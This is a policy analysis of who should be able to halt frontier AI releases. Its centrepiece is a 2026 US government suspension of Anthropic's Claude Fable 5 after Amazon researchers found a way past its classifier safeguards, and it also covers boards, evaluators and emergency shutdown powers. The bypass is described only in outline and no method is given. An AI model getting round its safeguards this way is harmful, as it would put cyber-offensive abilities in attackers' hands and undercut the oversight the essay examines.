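Anthropic relies much more on the power to choose directors. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed the trust to eventually elect a majority of the board.

The trustees can decide who fills those seats. They can't stop a release, order a test or set a safety standard themselves, but they can influence those decisions by choosing directors who care about safety, by talking to them, and through the prospect of replacing them later. Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain major changes to the company.

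OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its committee can halt a particular release. At Anthropic, a trustee who thinks a model due out next week is too dangerous would have to persuade directors or management, because replacing directors would probably take too long to affect that release.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Under the previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, but the trustees had no veto. Whether they objected isn't public.

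Anthropic's trust has one advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, because its trustees own no shares in the company, while OpenAI's committee belongs to a nonprofit with a very large stake. But a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, so the trustees could lose their power if they used it in a way that most investors strongly opposed.

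Over time, the power to choose directors may still matter more than the power to veto a release. Most decisions that make a model safe or dangerous, such as how much to spend on security, are not about whether to release it. A board that cares about safety can affect all of these decisions, so a trust that chooses such a board might prevent more harm than a committee that sees each model only near the end of development. There is much less evidence about this than about the committee's delays, because it is hard to tell what a different board would have done.

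### Too cautious, uninformed or inactive

There is almost no sign that OpenAI's committee is too cautious. It had requested two formal delays by May 2026, apparently without opposition, and Astra went on sale despite being the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A committee strongly biased toward stopping releases would probably have drawn more attention.

The committee's more likely weakness is a lack of knowledge. Its members are part-time, have no publicly known staff and get most of their information from the company they oversee. Before the Hugging Face attack, even OpenAI's staff misjudged the warnings, so a committee that relied on that staff would probably have misjudged them too. This evidence concerns the members' working conditions, and it would carry less weight if OpenAI published records showing that the members received full reports in June.

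The strongest case that the committee failed to act concerns OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a slower and less secret matter. OpenAI said in 2024 that its safety framework would need the committee's approval. The company promised to review the framework at least once a year, but last updated it in April 2025. It also planned to update the framework before any model became Critical, because the existing version doesn't specify the safeguards such a model needs. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI had to decide on safeguards while the model was already waiting for release.

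The committee could have noticed this without inside information about rogue agents, by comparing the document with the company's forecasts, and could then have asked for a new version. Perhaps its members did ask and management was slow, or they thought new safeguards mattered more than updating the document. But a committee without a written standard for Critical models has to decide what is safe enough under the pressure of a launch, when a delay costs the company most.

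The lawsuit in California could clarify what happened in the weeks before the attack. If the state obtains the committee's records, the important ones will be from 27 June to 7 July, when staff had linked the suspicious activity to the evaluation and the company was about to resume testing. If nobody told the committee, it needs better information, but more reports and more staff might not have helped if its members knew and let the tests resume.

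## The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. Anthropic had no prior agreement with the department about such powers, unlike OpenAI, which had agreed to its safety committee's powers before the committee used them.

### From launch to shutdown

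On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for repairing such flaws before criminals can use them. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts.

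The government knew about the launch. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the administration and the UK's AI Security Institute had both reviewed Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told officials about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

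On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It tells federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticized the suspension, notes that Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day review and that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

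Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

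The next day, officials called Anthropic and asked it to take Fable 5 down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more time and information. At 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

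Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June, the department let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### A halt without an agreed trigger

Nobody had specified in advance what would cause Anthropic to lose control of a release. The executive order created no such condition and the department had published no criteria, so Anthropic had no threshold to plan its safety work around. The case shows how an outside recipient behaved when it took a decision from a developer, but it doesn't test a transfer that both sides had designed.

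The government gained only a veto over who could use the models, while Anthropic kept the models, the engineers and the ability to change the safeguards.

It isn't clear who received control. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the outcome came from a struggle for influence. Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders all took part, and Lutnick seems to have mattered less. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask who could decide to restore access (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

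### What the officials knew

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way past the safeguards. It had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the directive. It argued that the flaws Fable 5 had found in that report were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

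*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson, reports that the reason Lutnick gave in his letter was the danger of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries using the models. According to Anthropic, he gave no details.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House committee hearing that was mainly about his bureau's funding. Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) dates the hearing to 15 July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on the basis of a phone call and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

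That answer makes the timing of CAISI's work important. Transformer and other outlets have reported enough to reconstruct some of it.

| Date | What CAISI is known to have done |
|---|---|
| April | Reportedly tested an earlier Mythos model |
| Some days before the shutdown | Seems to have tested the new model |
| 12 June, before the letter | No public sign that it assessed Amazon's finding |
| 15 June | Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials |
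| By 30 June | Had tested both the old and the new safeguards |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the April testing. Transformer says that Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities but that CAISI had only a marginal part in the decision. None of the officials Politico names as being on the calls with Amodei worked at CAISI. So CAISI probably supplied some general knowledge of the model before the suspension, but there is no public evidence that it assessed the specific problem until afterward.

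A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had proof. The NSA has many people who understand hacking, but it had less than a day, and confirming that a bypass works is easier than establishing whether it gives an attacker anything new.

How much a bypass should raise the estimate of risk depends on how often testers find one in models with sound safeguards. Suppose officials start with a 0.5% chance that a model's safeguards have a dangerous hole, and that testers always find a bypass when there is one. If testers also find a bypass in 90% of models with sound safeguards, finding one raises the chance of a dangerous hole only to about 0.56%. If they find one in only 10% of sound models, the chance rises to about 4.8%. With a stopping threshold of 1%, only the second result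 would justify a halt. People who agree that Amazon's method worked could therefore disagree about what to do if they assume different rates.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the finding was of the common kind. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 prevented almost no harm from this technique, because an attacker could have used another model.

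Anthropic had a stake in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic, though many of them may not have seen the evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the opposite account, reporting that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. If the officials had good evidence of that, they had a strong case for at least a short halt.

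They may also have had reason to think the possible harm was unusually large. AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* cites an official who said a Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computers during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies. This is evidence of what a Mythos model can do when experts use it, but not that Fable 5's safeguards had failed.

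The department's choice of legal tool reduced the number of people who could raise doubts. When a company applies for an export license, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. Kessler told the committee that such a letter doesn't require the same sign-off, and that this one had no interagency review. Skipping that review allows the department to act within hours, which would be essential in a real emergency, but it also meant that no other department had to agree that there was an emergency.

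### Was Anthropic reckless?

Officials defend the suspension mostly by pointing to how Anthropic responded. Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and officials had heard Amodei compare the danger of its technology to that of a nuclear bomb. But when they told him about a hole in the safeguards, he wouldn't take the model down. One senior official called the company's response reckless. Another told Politico that export controls were a "last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

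People close to Anthropic dispute almost all of this. They say that the first call came with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat, that nobody begged, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Officials also claim that Anthropic told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which the company says is false.

On the earlier figures, a short pause for testing is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, so an unbiased official could ask for one on quite weak evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, takes roughly this position in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the White House asked, even though he concludes there was no real jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). An 18-day suspension is harder to defend. It would be reasonable if the testing took that long, but much less so if officials spent the time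 negotiating over other things.

Anthropic's main argument was that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a standard that justified a recall over one such weakness would stop essentially all new releases of frontier models. Many security experts agree that no known method makes a model immune to jailbreaks.

An administration official gave Axios a partial answer, that other models don't reach the level of ability that Mythos set. The same flaw in safeguards is more serious in a more capable model. But this supports the halt only if the flaw gives users access to those greater abilities, and Anthropic claimed that Amazon's method had released nothing specific to Mythos. So the argument about standards depends on the disputed technical evidence.

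If Anthropic is right that no amount of care would remove every narrow weakness, the threat of such a halt also gives developers little reason to build better safeguards. They still have a strong reason to do what the White House asks. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was licensing in all but name.

OpenAI's behavior fits that prediction. On 26 June, it limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, though Sam Altman said the process wasn't optimal. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has ways to restrict their models if they don't follow the procedure in the executive order. Review under the order is still voluntary, but a developer that declines it has to consider the suspension of Anthropic's model.

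### The quarrel over military use

The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. In March, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company. Anthropic challenged the label in court. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI four days after he took the job. Transformer reports that some people attributed his removal partly to hostility toward Anthropic.

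*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Sacks denied the military dispute had influenced the export controls. His denial is weak evidence on its own, because he had publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to gain favorable regulation. But other evidence also casts some doubt on revenge as the motive. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon had exempted Mythos from its ban on most Anthropic products, and the NSA was using it. Both sides called their meetings that spring productive. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, though OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government.

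A separate disagreement about foreign access may explain more. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that would receive Mythos, and the company later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to a source close to Anthropic, Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked.

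If the *Post* is right, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to do something the NSA already wanted. Albergotti also reports, citing a single source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company during talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

The administration does not appear to have a general bias toward stopping, since it had cut a planned 90-day review to 30 days and ruled out compulsory licensing because it worried about slowing American companies. But a recipient of control can have a normal stopping threshold for most developers and a much lower one for a developer it dislikes or distrusts. Distrust can be reasonable, since a company that extends its access list without asking may do so again, but dislike over an unrelated contract is bias. GPT-5.6 is the best available comparison,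 but OpenAI agreed to the restrictions before a full public launch, so officials never had to decide whether to impose them.

### A rule about nationality

Amazon's researchers found that users could get around a safeguard, and the department responded with a rule based on which country users came from, which was not well suited to that problem. If Anthropic had been able to follow the rule exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a security engineer at a British hospital would have lost access.

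The mismatch arose because Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns the movement of technology to foreigners. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving a controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as sending it abroad. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that his department had never before used this particular power, which covers emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that it applied, because people use these models over the internet and the regulations don't control remote access. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

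A manufacturer knows where it ships a machine, but Anthropic's users sign up with little more than an email address, and R Street points out that they can easily disguise their location. Even an honest American could pass the model's answers to someone abroad. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. But the directive forced the company to remove Fable 5 altogether, which officials had spent the afternoon asking it to do. It isn't known whether officials foresaw that result.

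In principle, it would have been better to block the reported technique and leave the rest of the model available. The department had the legal power to require a license, but it couldn't make this repair itself because only Anthropic knew how to retrain the safeguards. Officials could have kept asking Anthropic for a repair or, if they had the authority, ordered one by a certain date.

The order in which the models returned shows that a nationality rule can work in some settings. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and is more dangerous, but a group of US organizations regained access to it four days before the department cleared Fable 5. Mythos 5 had few users and officials could approve them by name, which nobody could do for the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable 5.

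### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique more than 99% of the time. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users of Fable 5 lost part of its benefit, at least until Anthropic improves the classifier.

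CAISI tested the safeguards with and without this addition. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If they did think that about the old version, the suspension looks less necessary, although strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's summary because the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

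The classifier was only part of the settlement. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three undertakings from Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement goes further:

- It will give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests.

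- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the repairs for independent testing.

- It will set up teams for joint research and supply a significant amount of computing power for the government's tests.

- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of these undertakings continue work Anthropic was already doing. Most should also leave officials better informed the next time someone reports a bypass, which addresses the main weakness of the June decision. But the undertakings cover far more than the flaw Amazon found. Concessions this broad could tempt a recipient to halt safe models, much as Yerramilli's investor threatens healthy firms, but no public evidence shows that officials acted for this reason.

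Anthropic regained control only conditionally, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. A broken commitment is something like a trigger, but a change in circumstances could mean almost anything. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that he also wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is odd wording under an executive order that rules out compulsory approval.

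Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks, which may provide a clearer trigger. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities beyond those of existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack and was easy to find. In June, the two sides were in effect arguing about the first two criteria without a shared way to measure them. Developers may write a scale that is too lenient, so someone else would need to set the score at which a model must be taken down.

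### What outsiders still can't determine

On 3 August, five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority, which agencies decide, how a company can appeal, and what it takes to lift a restriction (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). One of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so even a senator likely to be told about secret rules had to ask what they were. The senators accepted that the officials may have been responding to a real danger, but objected that unpredictable halts would push customers toward Chinese models. Later proposals would give the government explicit powers to shut models down, which could settle whether it has the authority but not whether the June decision was sound.

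Nobody outside the government can say what the NSA concluded about Amazon's finding, or whether CAISI's earlier tests reached the people who made the decision. Nor can anyone say whether the suspension prevented an attack. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the halt reflected good secret evidence, a misreading of weak evidence, or hostility toward Anthropic, so a biased recipient of control can look the same to them as an ignorant one.

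The House members asked whether the department had evaluated other public models against the same standard, and the answer would help to separate these explanations. If the department had found before 12 June that rival models gave the same answers, and still restricted only Anthropic's, bias or some undisclosed concern about foreign access becomes much more likely. If it hadn't checked, the officials acted without a comparison that Anthropic says it had made by the evening of 12 June. If it had checked and the other models could not do what Fable 5 did, Anthropic's main defense would be wrong.

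## How to choose and limit the recipient

The officials who suspended Fable 5 used a veto that nobody had designed for AI releases. In 2026, politicians and developers also proposed recipients with powers planned in advance, and a few recipients already exist. Some could stop a release, while others could only advise on it.

| Recipient | Could it stop a release? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
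| California state officials | Yes, in an emergency | Recommended, not yet law |
| California's independent verification organizations | No | Law signed in September |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | Not at first | Developers were discussing it in September |
| Dario Amodei's federal agency | Yes | Proposed |
| European Commission | Yes, within the EU | In force since August |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Agreements in place |

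### What each plan would allow

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials could use that power when a company refuses to contain its own system (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The legislature would have to create the power, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will move quickly to get the legislation passed.

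The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September gives outsiders a weaker role. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the state will certify independent verification organizations, which will review models for risks and make recommendations.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body in July. TechCentral reports that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American securities industry funds and the government oversees. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing it in mid-September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht,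 2026).

Amodei argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. The agency's power would depend on what it had to prove before blocking one. Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the bill seems to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. On 19 November, three members of Congress outlined a separate bill that would include emergency authority to stop dangerous models, but neither bill is law.

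The European Commission already has the power to halt a release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's (2024) rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission doesn't approve models before release, and its power covers only the EU market. The fine may also be too small to deter the largest companies. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined at most $1.2 billion, so it might ignore the request if doing so earned it $2 billion.

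Britain's AI Security Institute is a respected tester, but it isn't a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Nobody in Britain has the power to stop a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety.

### What the law tells the recipient to weigh

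If a recipient would consider only some gains and losses, a legal duty can require it to consider the others. Flint's emergency managers had no such duty to consider public health, but a law on AI could require officials to weigh both the harm a halt might prevent and what the public would lose from it.

The standard of evidence can matter as much as the list of things to weigh. If "compelling evidence" of a catastrophe means that one is more likely than not, California's officials could stop a model only when the probability is above 50%. That threshold is right only if the harm would be no larger than the benefit of continuing. If the harm would be 100 and shutting down a widely used model would lose benefits worth 10, the right threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. A court might instead read the phrase as requiring compelling evidence that a serious risk exists, which would let officials act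 even if the catastrophe probably won't happen.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* likewise criticizes California's plan and the new federal outline for relying on judgment rather than measurements. Legislators could state how likely and how large a harm must be to trigger emergency powers. California law already addresses size by defining a catastrophic risk as one event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers and officials would argue over whether a harm met a stated probability, because nobody can measure such probabilities well.

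A duty should also specify whose gains and losses count. By the state's own count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. If California received half of the benefit of a release and a tenth of the harm, an official who cared only about California would have a threshold of about 4.8% instead of 1%. A similar concern for the local economy seems to have made state bank supervisors more lenient.

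### Who pays and appoints the evaluators

Outside evaluators usually work under contract to the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that this can create a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR said at a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", so that the labs will want to keep working with them.

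An evaluator can face this pressure without being paid a fee. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as computing credits from laboratories it works with. An evaluator that lost these would struggle to do its job at all.

Even a modest risk of losing access can make an evaluator too permissive. Suppose an evaluator values its access to a developer at 10, and issuing a warning brings a 20% chance of losing that access. If it fails to warn about a model that later does harm, it will lose reputation that it values at 50. Warning then carries an expected loss of 2, so the evaluator will warn only if it thinks the chance of harm is above 4%.

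California's report suggests that the state might assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one. The state would also license auditors and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or technical skill. In the example, assignment means that the evaluator is no longer penalized for a warning. But if it isn't penalized for false alarms either, it has a reason to warn about every model. The state would therefore have to check how often an auditor's warnings were justified.

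The whole industry would fund the body Hassabis proposes, so any one developer would have less influence over it than through a direct contract. Most of its board members would be independent, but it could still be reluctant to adopt a standard that every large developer disliked. Government funding avoids that problem but gives politicians influence over the evaluators, which they might use to favor a local company or punish one they had quarreled with.

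### Staff and access

An independent evaluator still needs enough people and information to reach its own conclusion. Anthropic has given six METR researchers the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this but said six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory. They would have to read the company's risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing tests of their own. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

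OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research provides for a team of six inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

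Formal access is also less useful if employees are unwilling to talk. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

A law could make access harder to withdraw. An updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would reportedly guarantee verification organizations a place inside the companies. But each additional person with access to a model's files gives a thief another way to get them. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may also come to share its outlook.

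Better staff and access won't make poor tests reliable. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside the settings where researchers tested it. Even a recipient with an excellent staff may therefore have to decide while still very uncertain.

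### Separating the tester from the decider

A tester who also decides whether to order a halt may skew the results to justify the decision. If one body estimates the risk and another decides what to do about it, outsiders can see whether a halt came from a high risk estimate or a low stopping threshold. California's verifiers, for example, would test models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, while the state would hold the shutdown power.

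Some information may get lost between the tester and the decider. Suppose the tester estimates one model's risk at 0.2% and another's at 2%, and labels both "low risk". An unbiased decider who sees only the label faces an average risk of 1.1% and stops both. If the tester had reported the percentages, the decider would have released the first model, which is worth about 0.8 on average. So the tester should report a probability and its uncertainty, and let the decider judge whether the risk is acceptable.

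Separating the decider from the tester also fails if the decider can ignore the tester, as may have happened with Fable 5. A law could require the decider to obtain a written estimate before acting, or within a day or two afterward if the emergency is too urgent.

A shared standard would make those estimates easier to compare. The bill behind the September law would create a commission to write standards for auditors and procedures for suspending or ending their registration, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But if tests are uniform, developers know what to prepare for, so evaluators still need some freedom to invent their own.

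### Partial restrictions

California's report recommends the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. Developers would prepare ways to stop a training run, disable autonomous agents or restrict access, and independent specialists would test them regularly, according to Al Bayan's Arabic news report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

Giving an unbiased recipient an option short of full shutdown changes when it should intervene. Suppose the stakes are the same as before, but the recipient can disable the model's agents, which keeps 70% of the benefit and reduces the possible harm from 100 to 10. It should then disable the agents once the risk passes about 0.33%, and shut the model down completely only above about 6.5%, instead of at 1%. Developers would therefore face more interventions but fewer complete shutdowns.

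The drawback of a partial measure is that someone has to know whether it will work. An official facing an attack in progress may be unable to tell whether disabling the agents would be enough, and a rule that favored the mildest measure too strongly could cause a dangerous delay. Officials could instead order the broader halt first and narrow it within days. Even a complete shutdown has limits. According to California's report, officials would find it hard to disable a model already running on outside servers.

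### How several vetoes add up

Giving more people a veto reduces missed halts but quickly increases false ones. Suppose three reviewers, whose errors are independent, each wrongly stop 10% of acceptable models and miss 10% of dangerous ones. If any one of them can halt a model, together they will stop about 27% of acceptable models and miss 0.1% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Acceptable models wrongly stopped | Dangerous models missed | Average value if 2% are dangerous |
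|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can stop a model | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.71 |
| Two of the three must agree to stop it | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.90 |
| All three must agree to stop it | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.44 |

If any one of three reviewers can veto a model, an acceptable model passes only when all three clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, of the time. Requiring all three to agree on a halt almost never stops an acceptable model, but it lets through more than a quarter of the dangerous ones.

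When 2% of models are dangerous, a single reviewer would produce an average value of 0.68, and giving two more reviewers a veto barely improves on that. Requiring two of the three to agree works much better. Letting any one reviewer stop a model becomes the better choice once more than about 8% of models are dangerous. At 20%, it is worth 0.56, compared with 0.22 for the two-out-of-three rule.

These figures assume that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If they all rely on the same developer's data, they will all miss any danger that the data don't show. If this happens with 5% of dangerous models and each reviewer still misses 10% overall, three reviewers with separate vetoes will together miss about 5% of dangerous models instead of 0.1%. Giving one reviewer a different source of information may help more than adding another reviewer who reads the same file.

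Laws can create several vetoes without anyone planning the combination. The sponsors of the new federal outline want it to be a minimum that states can exceed, so a future developer might need to satisfy a federal agency, California and the European Commission. The effect wouldn't be quite the same as in the table, because the Commission's decision covers only its own market, but a model could easily be subject to more false halts than any one legislature intended.

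### Overruling a cautious body at a known cost

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann studied how a government can overrule a strict central banker in a crisis without losing the benefit of the banker's strictness. In her model, the government appoints the kind of banker Rogoff recommended, but can overrule them if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance.

The banker in the earlier example gives inflation four times its proper weight. Ordinary shocks move employment by two points, and the government would gain at most about 1.9 by overruling her. If the penalty for overruling her is 4, the government leaves her alone, and people continue to expect low inflation.

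Then a shock cuts employment by six points, an event too rare to affect what people normally expect. Left alone, the banker would set inflation at about 1.5. The government would prefer about 3.6 and would gain about 9.5 by overruling her, so she raises inflation to about 2.2, just enough that the government's gain from overruling her would be no larger than the loss it would incur by doing so. The government therefore never has to overrule her. Lohmann found that society does best when the banker is somewhat biased and the government's loss from overruling her is substantial but not prohibitive.

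An AI safety body might have to decide whether to allow the release of a model that would be worth 10 to hospitals under attack but has a 3% chance of causing a harm of 100. Releasing it is worth 6.7 on average, but a body that counts only a tenth of the benefit would stop it. The government will overrule the body if its loss from doing so is 2. The body can avoid this by offering the model to hospitals alone, provided that the limited release is worth at least 4.7. The government would not accept a loss of 2 to release an ordinary model worth less than 1, so the body's threat to developers still holds in ordinary cases.

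It is hard to decide how politically difficult an override should be. If it is too easy, developers will lobby for one after every halt, and if it is too difficult, the body will ignore the possibility. Publicity is one way to make overrides more difficult. New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 let the government replace the central bank's objective only by a public order that lasted up to a year. Similarly, a state governor who overruled an AI safety body could be required to publish the body's estimate of the risk and explain the decision. That requirement would do little to deter the governor if voters ignored it.

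### Different recipients for small and large problems

The best recipient may depend on the size of the problem. Rafael Repullo's *Who Should Act as Lender of Last Resort?* (2000) asks which agency, the central bank or the deposit insurer, should decide whether to support a bank whose depositors are withdrawing their money. Both can learn how sound the bank is but can't prove it in court, so the law can't tell them when to lend, but it can assign the decision according to how much money the bank needs. Repullo concludes that the central bank should deal with small withdrawals and the deposit insurer with large ones.

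Each agency in the model looks after its own money. In a simplified version, a bank owes its depositors 100. With support, its assets will end up worth either 120 or nothing, while closing it now would raise 60. A failure also does 20 in wider damage, which both agencies take into account. If we count everyone's gains and losses, support is right when the bank has at least a 43% chance of recovery.

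| Loan the bank needs | Chance of recovery the central bank requires | Chance of recovery the deposit insurer requires |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43% | 50% |
| 60 | 75% | 50% |

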